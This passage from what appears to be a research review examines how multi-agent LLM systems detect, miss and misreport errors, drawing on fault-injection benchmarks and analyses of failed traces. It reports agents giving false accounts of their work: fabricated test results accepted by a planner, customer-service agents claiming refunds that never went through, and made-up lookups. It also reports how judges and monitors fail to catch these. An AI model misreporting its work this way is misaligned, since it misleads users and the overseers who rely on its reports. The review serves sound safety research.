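| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 18.3% |

These errors occurred naturally, rather than being planted. The orchestrator helped most with omissions, which it could fill in from another worker's report, and least with wrong numbers, which someone would have to recompute. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall in omissions to the way the orchestrator combines the reports, so it may have supplied missing facts without noticing that a worker had left them out.

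The effects of dividing the work were much larger. On financial analysis, a central orchestrator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could look into filings, news and operations in parallel. In a crafting game, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps. The orchestrator assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to three separate workers, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. Effects this large could easily hide any gain from the orchestrator catching mistakes.

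A smaller test on web research used models from three companies, mixing strong and weak models from the same company. For all three, strong workers under a weak orchestrator beat weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, that arrangement also beat an all-strong team, 42% to 32%. Good workers seem to have mattered more than a good orchestrator, though the test didn't count how many errors each orchestrator caught.

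### OrchestraBench: faults that stay in the prompt

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the previous step's result. They then presented the same computation as a loan application that passes from an intake officer to an approval manager. Each figure below is the share of 30 Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs that still ended with the right answer.

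| Fault | Arithmetic | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| An earlier result in the context is wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| A step runs too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the agent did the arithmetic by hand. When the instruction was ambiguous, it sometimes guessed the intended operation. It never recovered from the other three faults. Retrying only repeated the error because the fault was still in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern, except that Opus recovered from 10% of the conflicting outputs.

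The test leaves the agent little chance to score above zero. For example, if the prompt for the averaging step gives the year's rainfall as 840 mm, the agent divides by twelve and gets 70. It has no files to open, and nothing in the prompt suggests that the total should be 905. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of these errors is partly built into the chain. In a chain of seven steps, each of the three hidden faults corrupted exactly five later results because every step used the previous one. The agent has a better chance with conflicting outputs, since it could in principle notice the conflict, although it may have no way of telling which output is right.

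Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that was free to correct errors and was given the true value from the previous step. It recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures. With the same freedom but without the true value, it recovered from 8%, about the same as the ordinary agents. So nearly all of the gain came from having the true value. In normal use, a controller would need an outside check to supply it.

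In OrchestraBench, a single agent carries out all the steps and the prompts simulate a team's failures, so it also isn't really a test of a hierarchy. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it plants 15 kinds of fault (eight inside agents and seven between them) in actual multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and Camel. According to Chen and colleagues, MAS-FIRE measures reliability across fault types, models and team structures but not how many later steps an error reaches.

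### Messages that disappear and messages that shrink

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered only with the messages between agents and left the agents and their tools unchanged. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of Qwen on 100 tasks from online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The faults included losing a message, delaying it past a deadline, replaying an old one, changing its content and removing part of it.

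In the *sequential* team, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision. The *flat* team is the same except that the worker's evidence also goes straight to the deciding agent. In the *hierarchical* team, a supervisor delegates the task to one worker, checks the worker's evidence and makes the final decision.

With a fault present, the flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, the sequential team 3.3% and the hierarchical team 3.2%. The flat team did better because Zhou and colleagues interfered with the message to the verifier or supervisor, and the flat team had an extra, direct copy that arrived intact. When they blocked a different message, such as the request to the worker, the flat team had almost no advantage. At most 4.5% of failed runs succeeded after a change of model, compared with 19% to 27% after a switch to the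 flat design.

The supervisor's 3.2% therefore shows the effect of damaging the only copy of the evidence, but it is a poor measure of the supervisor's judgement. A supervisor could also ask the worker to resend the evidence, but in a sample of 110 administration runs, neither the hierarchical nor the sequential team made another tool call after losing it, and all 110 runs failed. When an observation went missing earlier, while the worker was still browsing, the worker often fetched another one and the task succeeded.

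### Which faults went unnoticed

Zhou and colleagues call a failure *silent* if the run continued past the fault with no rejection or stop and then failed. Overall, 20.7% of failures were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault in the message | Failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content changed | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
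| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

The table leaves out runs that survived the fault, so these figures aren't miss rates. When a failure isn't silent, the surrounding software may have stopped the run without any agent noticing a problem. Still, the difference between missing and incomplete messages is large, and it matches what happens to single agents when a tool returns half its data.

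The flat team's results suggest that the extra copy helps much less when nothing seems to be wrong:

| Tasks | Flat team's success when the evidence message is lost | When part of it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | 93–100% | 2% |
| Software repair | 79–100% | 0% |
| Office work | 43–100% | 0% |

The ranges cover the three models and include only tasks that the team could solve without a fault, so the middle column makes the results look somewhat better than they are. Even so, the direct copy rescued most runs when the other message never arrived and almost none when it arrived incomplete. When the other message is missing, the deciding agent has only the direct copy to use, but when it is incomplete, the agent has to notice that the two differ.

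The scoring may exaggerate this, because some tasks require the right evidence as well as the right answer. In one forum run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required fields. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure. Requiring the evidence seems reasonable for testing a verifier, but a user who only wanted the answer would count more runs as successes.

### What a format check lets through

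The detector in Babu and Agrawal's self-healing orchestrator compares each message with a list of required fields. A program like this should have caught the incomplete forum message.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested what such checks miss. The task is to work out how value-added tax applies to a cross-border sale, which takes five decisions: what kind of product is being sold, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether an exemption applies, and whether the seller or the buyer accounts for the tax. A rule engine supplies the correct answer for each decision. The controller keeps ledgers like those in Magentic-One but is an ordinary program with no language model. It rejects a worker's result and asks for another attempt if the format is wrong, a required field or rule citation is missing, or the decision conflicts with the cited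 rule.

Santos divided the five decisions among one, two, three or five workers. Without planted faults, the designs with two and three workers got 83% of cases right, compared with 72% for one worker and 77% for five. Timeouts and a tool outage did no lasting damage in any design. After one of these faults, the single worker restarted and scored 16 points higher than it had without a fault. Unless that difference is noise, the restart must have done more than undo the fault.

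When Santos planted one false record in the correct format, accuracy fell in every design. It fell most in the designs that split the work most finely, which reversed the earlier ranking.

This is probably because, in the five-worker design, only the worker that decides which country's rules apply receives the seller's and buyer's countries. If the planted record names the wrong country, the next worker looks up that country's rate, finds it in the table and cites a genuine rule. Every check passes, and later workers can't compare the record with the original countries unless an earlier record happens to repeat them. A worker that handles the whole case has the facts needed to notice the error.

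A format check can thus catch an omission if the format has a place for the missing item, but it can't detect a false value that is well formed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes the same distinction for checks at each handoff, which catch malformed or out-of-range content but pass content that is wrong in other ways.

### Why hierarchy looks strong in one study and weak in another

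In both of these apparently conflicting studies, the better design gives the agent that makes the final decision a second source that the fault didn't affect. In Huang's hierarchical teams, the higher-level agent hears from several agents that worked on the same problem, only one of which is faulty. In Zhou's flat team, the deciding agent gets an undamaged copy of the evidence. Zhou's supervisor has only one worker and one message, so it is in much the same position as the last agent in Huang's linear teams.

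The faults also differ in whether the controller could repair them. A capable model can find and fix a bug planted in a program, but it can't reconstruct a lost message or a corrupted total without another source for the information, so on those faults a good controller and a careless one score about the same. The tests with results that favour hierarchy mostly used errors that a reader could check, while the tests in which faults passed straight through the hierarchy mostly removed or replaced information that the controller had no other way to get.

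Neither kind of test measures a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for a model acting as controller, which would answer the question most directly. The closest evidence comes from the Inspector, whose results differed enormously between planted errors and errors the team made itself.

A second source doesn't guarantee the right decision either. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which at least one agent in the group had the right answer on 95.5% of difficult science questions, but the group's final answer was right on only 87.4%. The second source also has to be independent of the fault. If a folder's listing omits October, two workers sent to that folder will both report 840 mm.

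## Studies of recorded runs that failed

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the faults. They can also collect runs that failed on their own and read the traces backwards from the wrong answer. These traces contain the errors that agents make without intervention, along with any evidence that could have exposed them. Researchers can't use these traces to measure how often controllers catch errors, because a run usually succeeds when the controller catches the error in time, and the collection leaves out successful runs.

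The most detailed study of this kind is *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Eighty-eight of the runs come from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, another benchmark that needs a lot of web browsing. Magentic-One produced 29 of the 88 runs, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of specialists for each question, produced the other 59. The remaining seven of the 95 runs come from a mixture of systems and are too few to compare.

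### What the record contains

For each run, an annotator filled in 38 fields about the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The most important fields cover:

- where the fault entered and what kind of fault it was
- which later steps reused the error
- whether the trace held evidence against the error before the end, and what the agents did with it
- whether anyone flagged a problem, how the system responded, and whether the response removed the error
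- whether the surrounding software, rather than an agent, produced the final answer

Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated the traces, with a separate instance reading each one in full. It had to tie every event to a specific step so that readers could look it up. Wang and colleagues did not have people check the records themselves, but they compared the records with the human labels in Who&When, which they had withheld during annotation.

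Those labels mark the "decisive" step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Some disagreement is reasonable because the definitions differ. When Claude chose an earlier step, it was usually because the plan or the list of facts already contained a wrong assumption that the decisive step merely acted on.

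### Early errors and unused evidence

In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, the most common kind of fault (42%) was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a lookup it never performed. Misread or dropped observations accounted for 11%.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on, for a total of 60 runs (88% of the 68). In one of these 60, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

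In these runs, some agent usually had the evidence, unlike in the experiments where a supervisor failed because it never received it. The totals don't show how often that agent was the controller. A worker may have seen the contradiction and left it out of its report.

The evidence may also look clearer than it did at the time, because Claude knew that every run had failed and had been told to look for contradictions. Someone who knows that the rainfall total should be 905 mm will see a folder listing with twelve names as evidence against 840 mm, but an agent with no reason to doubt the total will not. Successful runs probably contain apparent contradictions too, and a controller that stopped for each of them would raise many false alarms. To find out how many, an annotator would have to read a mix of successful and failed runs without knowing which was which.

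Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have caught the error in 74% of runs, and that checking beliefs against the environment would have caught it in 43%. These estimates are judgments from reading traces, and nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place. The first estimate seems optimistic, because agents in 60 runs had the evidence in their input and ignored it, and a judge running on the same model could easily do the same.

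### A test that nobody ran

An appendix illustrates the record with a walkthrough of one run of HyperAgent, a coding system in which a planner directs several specialist agents. The task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python charting library, where code attached to one slider stopped the other controls from responding.

1. After the code change, the executor wrote a test script and ran it.
2. The script opened an interactive window that a person would have had to operate. Its only output was a message about the font cache.
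3. The executor noted that the chart needed manual operation. Its report nevertheless listed the steps of an interaction and concluded that the problem "has been resolved". The report ended with the sentence "The above output is just an example".
4. The planner thanked the executor for the results, stated that the solution "has been tested", and ended the task.

The warning was in the report, so the planner could have caught this without the trace. The code change may have been correct, but the planner had no evidence either way. Requiring the planner to see a test's output before calling it a test would have helped more than a longer report.

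### Magentic-One flags loops and then repeats them

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The flag came from the agent that made the error or its controller in 17 of those runs, from a tool or verifier in nine, and from another agent in three. In 14 more runs, an agent expressed uncertainty but nobody followed it up. The systems responded in some way in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

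| | Magentic-One (29 runs) | CaptainAgent (59 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace held evidence against the error | 90% | 64% |
| Someone flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| First fault was a fabrication | 7% | 39% |
| Median steps from the error to the end | 18 | 5 |

Magentic-One's higher detection rate comes from its progress ledger, which requires the controller to check for loops at every turn. But Wang and colleagues found that the new plans typically gave the agents a different task without correcting the mistaken belief that had caused the loop, so the agents ended up in a similar one. The ledger has no question about that belief. For example, if the controller wrongly believes that a weather service publishes October's rainfall on its website, it may notice that WebSurfer is in a loop, make a new plan, and send WebSurfer to another page of the same site.

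*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in teams whose agents hold private information. One of its categories, "detection without consequence", covers this kind of problem.

### Why these percentages are not detection rates

Failed runs alone can't show how often agents use contrary evidence, because they leave out the runs in which agents used it and succeeded. Of the 68 failed runs where agents had such evidence, they used it in 7, or 10%. If they also had similar evidence in another 140 runs, acted on it and got the right answer, the overall figure would be 147 of 208, or 71%.

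The finding that no response removed the error is weaker still, because it almost follows from what Claude recorded, which was the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. If an agent had fully repaired a fault in time, that fault would normally not have contributed to the final failure, and Claude would have recorded a different one.

The traces do contain successful repairs. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the fault later than the human annotators did, the annotators had picked a real error, but the agents later fixed it and a different error caused the failure. The study is therefore more useful for its description of how repairs fail than for its count of them.

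A collection that includes successes would be a better starting point. *MASIF* (2026) covers 1,828 traces of successful and failed runs, including 52 successes and 113 failures of Magentic-One. When two people audited 45 of the traces, they found 21 faults, spread over 11 traces, that the language-model annotator had missed. Both people independently found only five of the 21, so human readers miss a lot too.

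The systems are also dated. Every agent in the CaptainAgent runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might read its input more carefully, but we can't tell from a sample of old failures.

### Answers that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found Magentic-One runs that ended the same way. The controller prompted its language model to fill in the progress ledger, the model provider's content filter rejected the request, and the controller stopped. The software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

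A simple program searched all the raw Who&When traces for this pattern, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The filter stopped 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), and 25 of those ended with an invented final answer. It stopped none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs.

The failure was obvious at the lower level, where the provider returned an error code, but anyone who read only the final output would have seen an ordinary answer. No controller was still running to notice the failure, and the software above it had no rule for reporting that the run had crashed. Reporting that the run had ended early would have been much better than returning a guess.

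The crashes also complicate the other Magentic-One results. Of the 29 runs that Claude annotated, 16 ended with one of these answers, so nobody knows whether the controller in those runs would have used the evidence or repaired the error if it had been able to continue.

Who&When's human annotators attributed the failure to the controller in four of the 25 runs with invented answers, and to another agent, mostly WebSurfer, in the other 21. WebSurfer may well have made mistakes in those runs, but a better WebSurfer wouldn't necessarily have got past the content filter.

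### Finding the fault when the failure is already known

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When to test whether language models can locate a fault in a failed run. This is easier than the controller's usual job in one respect, because the model is told that the run failed and is given the full log.

GPT-4o still did badly. Its best score for naming the responsible agent was 53.5%, when it read the whole log at once. Its best score for naming the decisive step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time. On the short CaptainAgent runs, GPT-4o identified the right step only about 13% of the time when it read the whole log, less than the 19% expected from random guessing.

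Newer methods do better. CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, reconstructs the subtasks and the flow of data between steps, then works backwards through them. It identifies the right agent in 78% of the Magentic-One runs. It identifies the right step in 29% of those runs and in 52% of the CaptainAgent runs. Even a controller that detected every failure would therefore often repair the wrong thing if it had to find the fault from the log alone.

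People also find the task hard. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed those cases until they agreed. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of how to debug failed multi-agent runs, three trained annotators worked independently and all chose the same point of failure in 74% of cases. So an automatic method that disagrees with a human label isn't always wrong.

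### What MAST says about verification

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known classification of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 types in three groups. Across 1,642 traces, 23.5% of failures were in the "task verification" group, which consists of missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%) and stopping too early (6.2%).

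The combined 17.3% for missing and incorrect verification is a share of all the failures found, not of runs, and one run can have several failures. Wang and colleagues applied the same labels to their 95 runs and found missing or incomplete verification in 44 and incorrect verification in 44. They assigned an average of 2.9 labels per run, so these two types made up about 32% of their labels, nearly twice MAST's share. The MAST traces include successful runs and a different mix of systems, which may explain some of the difference.

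Different annotators may also explain some of it. Wang and colleagues point out that MAST's human annotators agreed well (kappa 0.88), but on only 15 traces, and that a language model labelled the full set. The HyperAgent run shows how much can depend on the choice of label. The planner accepted a test that nobody had run, but the human annotators did not use a verification label. They recorded that an agent disobeyed its role and that an agent withheld information.

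A verification label also doesn't identify which agent failed to verify, so MAST can't provide a miss rate for controllers. The label doesn't show what a better check would need to examine, either. In the 44 runs with incorrect verification, the original fault was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. Asking for the source of a claim would expose many of the fabrications, but it could miss a garbled handoff, because an agent can answer the wrong question using sound sources.

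### Do controllers or workers cause more failures?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, claim that workers account for only 32.4% of failures, which would make the controller the main source of failure. They ran four hierarchical systems with GPT-4o as the controller and sorted the failures by hand. They attributed errors in planning or in choosing a worker to the controller, and errors in using tools to the worker. The controller's share ranged from about 64% in a web-browsing system to 79% in a document-retrieval system.

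Who&When appears to contradict this. Among its Magentic-One runs, the human annotators blamed WebSurfer, a worker, more often than any other agent. One of the four systems in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* is modelled on Magentic-One and has the same set of workers, so a difference in design is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rules for assigning blame are very different:

| Study | Who assigned the blame | What they looked for |
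|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Who&When) | Three people | The agent at the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run |
| Zhu, Chen and colleagues | People | A planning or routing error (controller) or a tool-use error (worker) |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | Claude | The earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure |
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | A language model | Types of failure, without naming a responsible agent |

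A run that Wang, Wu and colleagues describe shows how the rule for assigning blame can change which agent is blamed. The user wanted something within a "5-minute walk". The controller noted this limit at step 14, WebSurfer ignored it at step 16, and the failure appeared at step 19. One reader could blame the controller for not enforcing the limit, and another could blame WebSurfer for not following it. A third could say the controller should have rejected the result when it came back, but that error has no obvious place in a scheme that sorts failures into planning errors and tool errors.

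Even with identical rules, a controller's share of the blame would be a poor measure of its ability to catch errors. For example, workers might make 100 errors that would each ruin a run, and controllers might make 50. If the controllers catch none of the workers' errors, they cause 33% of the failures. If they catch and repair 80, only 70 failures remain, and the controllers' share rises to 71% even though they made no more errors of their own. Zhu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related effect, in which a controller that absorbs a worker's error takes on extra work that can lead it to fail later. This partly explains the controller's high share.

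So the 32.4% can't be compared with the Who&When labels, and neither figure is a detection rate. The same paper's main experiment gives more direct evidence. It used 679 tasks in a synthetic environment with checks on intermediate steps, and scored each controller on how well it detected and recovered from workers' errors. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 97 out of 100 but completed only 29% of the tasks. GPT-5 scored 93 but completed only 12%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 25 and completed 7%.

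High scores like these suggest that controllers do notice errors. The scores are easier to explain if most of the errors were visible, since agents in the tool experiments also noticed visible errors about nine times in ten. Because the score combines detection with recovery, it doesn't show whether the weaker models had trouble noticing errors or recovering from them.

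## Tests of whether agents know that a task is finished

A controller often has only a worker's report that it is done to go on when deciding whether to move on, and the run ends when the controller declares the whole task done. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, the orchestrator decides from its workers' reports when a subtask is finished, then stops any work it considers unnecessary. If it declares a subtask finished too early, it may cancel the worker that would have found the mistake.

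Researchers test an agent's claim that it has finished a task by comparing the claim with the final state of the environment, such as the contents of a database. Most of these tests involve a single agent without a controller, so they show how far a controller could trust such a claim but not how it would respond to one.

### How often a worker's own check is right

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. In each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the environment as it stood then, and ran the official test on it. They compared the result with the agent's own checks, such as running tests or inspecting files. (Language models located these points and classified what the agents' checks had found.)

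The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. Their checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when a check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

That last figure is low because most first solutions were wrong. The averages imply that about 31% were correct, so a passed check raised the chance of a correct solution from about 31% to 52%. If 90% of first solutions had been correct, the same agents' passed checks would have been right about 95% of the time. A controller therefore needs to know how hard the task is for the worker before it can interpret the worker's claim that "I checked it".

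Agents kept working after their checks, so the 52% isn't the accuracy of their final answers. They repaired about half of the errors they detected, and accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the end of the run.

### Asking for a probability

A controller could ask how likely the work is to be correct instead of asking for a yes or no. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate agents running on the same model as the worker estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, some watched the work in progress, and some reviewed the finished change. Another set of reviewers had instructions to look for bugs first.

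| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average in the table is far too high, though looking for bugs brought the estimates closer to reality. For example, a change to a library catalogue was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results, but it failed. An ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a different function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it a 25% chance.

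Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping estimates of similar confidence and averaging the gaps between stated confidence and actual success. Looking for bugs reduced this error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. These were the lowest errors among the methods used before or after the work.

But a reviewer could be perfectly calibrated by giving every GPT solution a 35% chance of being correct, and a controller still couldn't tell which solutions to reject. The bug-hunting GPT reviewers came close to doing this. They lowered their estimates by about the same amount for correct and incorrect solutions, and their AUROC was 0.55, compared with 0.58 for ordinary review. Claude's reviewers lowered their estimates twice as much for incorrect solutions as for correct ones, which raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini's rose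 from 0.51 to 0.57. With only 100 tasks, both gains could be due to chance.

Estimates made during the work show the same problem. They fell as the run went on, but by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. GPT's late estimates had a calibration error of 0.19, lower than that of its bug-hunting reviews, but their AUROC was only 0.53.

For all three models, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished change did, but the differences are too small to be reliable. If they are real, seeing a plausible-looking solution may raise a reviewer's confidence more than it helps them judge whether the solution works. That would be a problem for a controller that sees only finished work.

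### Agents that tell customers a false success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines what agents say when they finish. The larger part of the study covers 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families handle simulated customer-service requests. A program checks whether each run left the database in the right state. For the 1,730 failed runs, Advani used text patterns to separate closing messages that claimed completion, such as "your refund has been processed", from those that admitted failure or passed the customer to a person. A human reader agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

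| Domain | Failures that were false successes | Completion claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 47–48% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 3% | about 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts and assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of completion. It is closer to what a controller needs to know, because a controller that receives "done" doesn't know whether the run failed. These agents succeeded in most runs, so most of their claims were true, even where nearly half of their failures were false successes.

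In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether a repair worked. This may discourage false claims, or expose them early enough for the agent to correct them. But telecom is the only domain of this kind, and it also differs from the others in many other ways.

The share of failures that were false successes varied a lot by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In its private reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

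Advani also studied AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated shopping, payment, music and email apps. Agents record either "success" or "fail" when they finish. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a status, it recorded "success" in 75.8%. This figure excludes two agent designs that never record a failure.

### What the model judges relied on

A controller that doubts a worker's claim could ask another model to read the record of the run. Advani tried this with five judge models and several kinds of prompt on about 300 of the tau2-bench runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best AUROC for separating false successes from real ones, 0.64, when it could not see the worker's closing message. It scored 0.58 when it could. Even with the full task specification, including the expected actions, it scored only 0.63.

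The judges gave too much weight to what the agent said about its own work. When they compared two failed runs, they usually rated the one with a confident closing message as more likely to have succeeded than the one where the agent admitted failure. An admission is reasonable evidence of failure, but the judges mistakenly treated the lack of one as evidence of success, even though the record of actions could have shown whether the refund went through.

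On AppWorld, the judges saw only the agent's calls to the apps, with no closing message. Their best AUROC was 0.54, and Advani concludes that they mistook long, complicated sequences of calls for completed work.

However, the AppWorld score doesn't show that the judges missed false successes. All the runs in that test had failed, and AUROC measured how well the judges separated agents that claimed success from those that admitted failure. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5.

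### Would word counts work on new tasks?

Advani also trained simple detectors without a large language model. They count words and pairs of words in a run, or calls to AppWorld's apps, and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks held out of training, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld.

The 0.95 has the same problem as the judges' 0.54. The detector learned to predict which failed runs had the status "success", which a controller can find out by reading the status.

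The score of 0.83 is more meaningful because that test included successful runs, but its design still favours the detector. Every false success contains a phrase that claims completion, because Advani used such phrases to identify them, but a successful run can end in any way. A detector can therefore do fairly well by learning to recognise claims, while a judge that accepts claims as true will do badly. Advani found that the detector scored nearly as well without the closing message, so the phrases can't be the whole explanation. But those scores appear to come from an easier test, in which the same tasks occur in training and testing. It would be fairer to compare false successes only with successful runs that also end in a claim.

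The detectors worked well on model families they had not seen, with an average AUROC of about 0.9. They did much worse in new domains, scoring at most 0.71 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest detector's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. Collecting that many examples requires many similar tasks, such as a company's thousands of refund requests, so a controller that invents new subtasks for every job could not do it.

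Detectors may also learn patterns that have little to do with the claim. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) warn in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that failed runs tend to be longer, so a detector can score well partly by measuring length.

Advani's comparison of the methods' practical value is misleading. When each method flagged 10% of runs for human review, the detector caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. On the judge's test runs, even a perfect method could catch only about 21% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs.

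Half of the detector's flags were false alarms. That is acceptable for choosing which claims to inspect, but not for rejecting work automatically.

### A forged confirmation

The customer-service agents often claimed success without good evidence, but an agent can also make a false claim because the evidence itself is false. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) ran 519 browser tasks twice, once on a normal copy of a website and once on a copy with a planted obstacle that a competent user could get around.

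In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return and received a forged response that reported success, although the server had recorded nothing. The agent declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. Without the forgery, the same model completed the task.

Six agents faced forged confirmations of this kind in 504 runs, and 70% of those runs failed. Across all kinds of obstacle, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. The obstacles did not cause all of these failures. On the normal websites, GPT-5.4-mini, which had the 85% rate, passed only a third of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the 54% rate, passed 72%.

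Yin and colleagues classify 75% of the six agents' failures as "belief failures", meaning that the agent ended the run as complete when it had not done everything the task required. The 75% figure excludes runs that their rules couldn't classify, most of which ended without a declaration. Including those runs lowers the share to about 66%.

A controller above the shopping agent would receive a report that the return had gone through, perhaps with a screenshot of the confirmation. Both would match what the shopping agent saw. To find the error, the controller would have to open the order page, or notice in the trace that the shopping agent never opened it.

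Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten artificial websites in *StressWeb* and also found that agents claimed more successes than they achieved, even under normal conditions. The gap was largest when buttons that normally need one click needed two. Agents then claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, and at that highest ratio at most 19% of the claims were true. The ratio partly reflects how much harder the change made the tasks. If an agent claims 50 successes, its ratio is 1.25 when it achieves 40 and 5 when it achieves only 10.

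### Measuring before claiming

These failures suggest refusing a worker's "done" until the worker has looked at the final result. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) tested this rule on computer-aided design (CAD) in *Done Is Not Correct*. Four models wrote code for mechanical parts from 13 written specifications, and a program measured the finished parts. In this study, a silent failure is a valid part that the agent claims is complete but that breaks at least one requirement, for example because a hole is in the wrong place.

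| Arrangement | Correct parts | Attempts claimed complete | Claims that were correct | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 64.1% | 98% | 64.1% | 14.1% |
| Agent must see measurements before claiming | 77.6% | 80.8% | 96.0% | 3.2% |
| Planner, coder and separate checker | 61.5% | 57.1% | 95.5% | 2.6% |

The measurements gave the size and position of each feature, but the agent still had to compare them with the specification to tell whether the part passed.

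Having measurements available wasn't enough to make agents' claims reliable. In an earlier version of the second arrangement, agents got the same measurements but could change their code and claim completion without measuring the new version. Only 68% of their claims were correct, and there were 14 silent failures in 156 attempts, compared with 5 in the later version. The difference in silent failures could be chance, but the difference in correct claims is too large for that. Some of these runs took place three months apart, so the requirement to measure new code may not be all that changed.

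The rule can't make an agent act on what it sees. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing with a hole 15 mm deep instead of 30 mm. It wrote in its final reply that the hole was only half the required length, but still ended the reply with "DONE".

Nearly half of the silent failures came from one bracket whose specification can be read in two ways. Excluding that bracket, the rates were 11.1% for a single attempt, 1.4% with required measurements and zero with a separate checker, so the ambiguity doesn't explain the improvement.

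### Does a separate controller do better?

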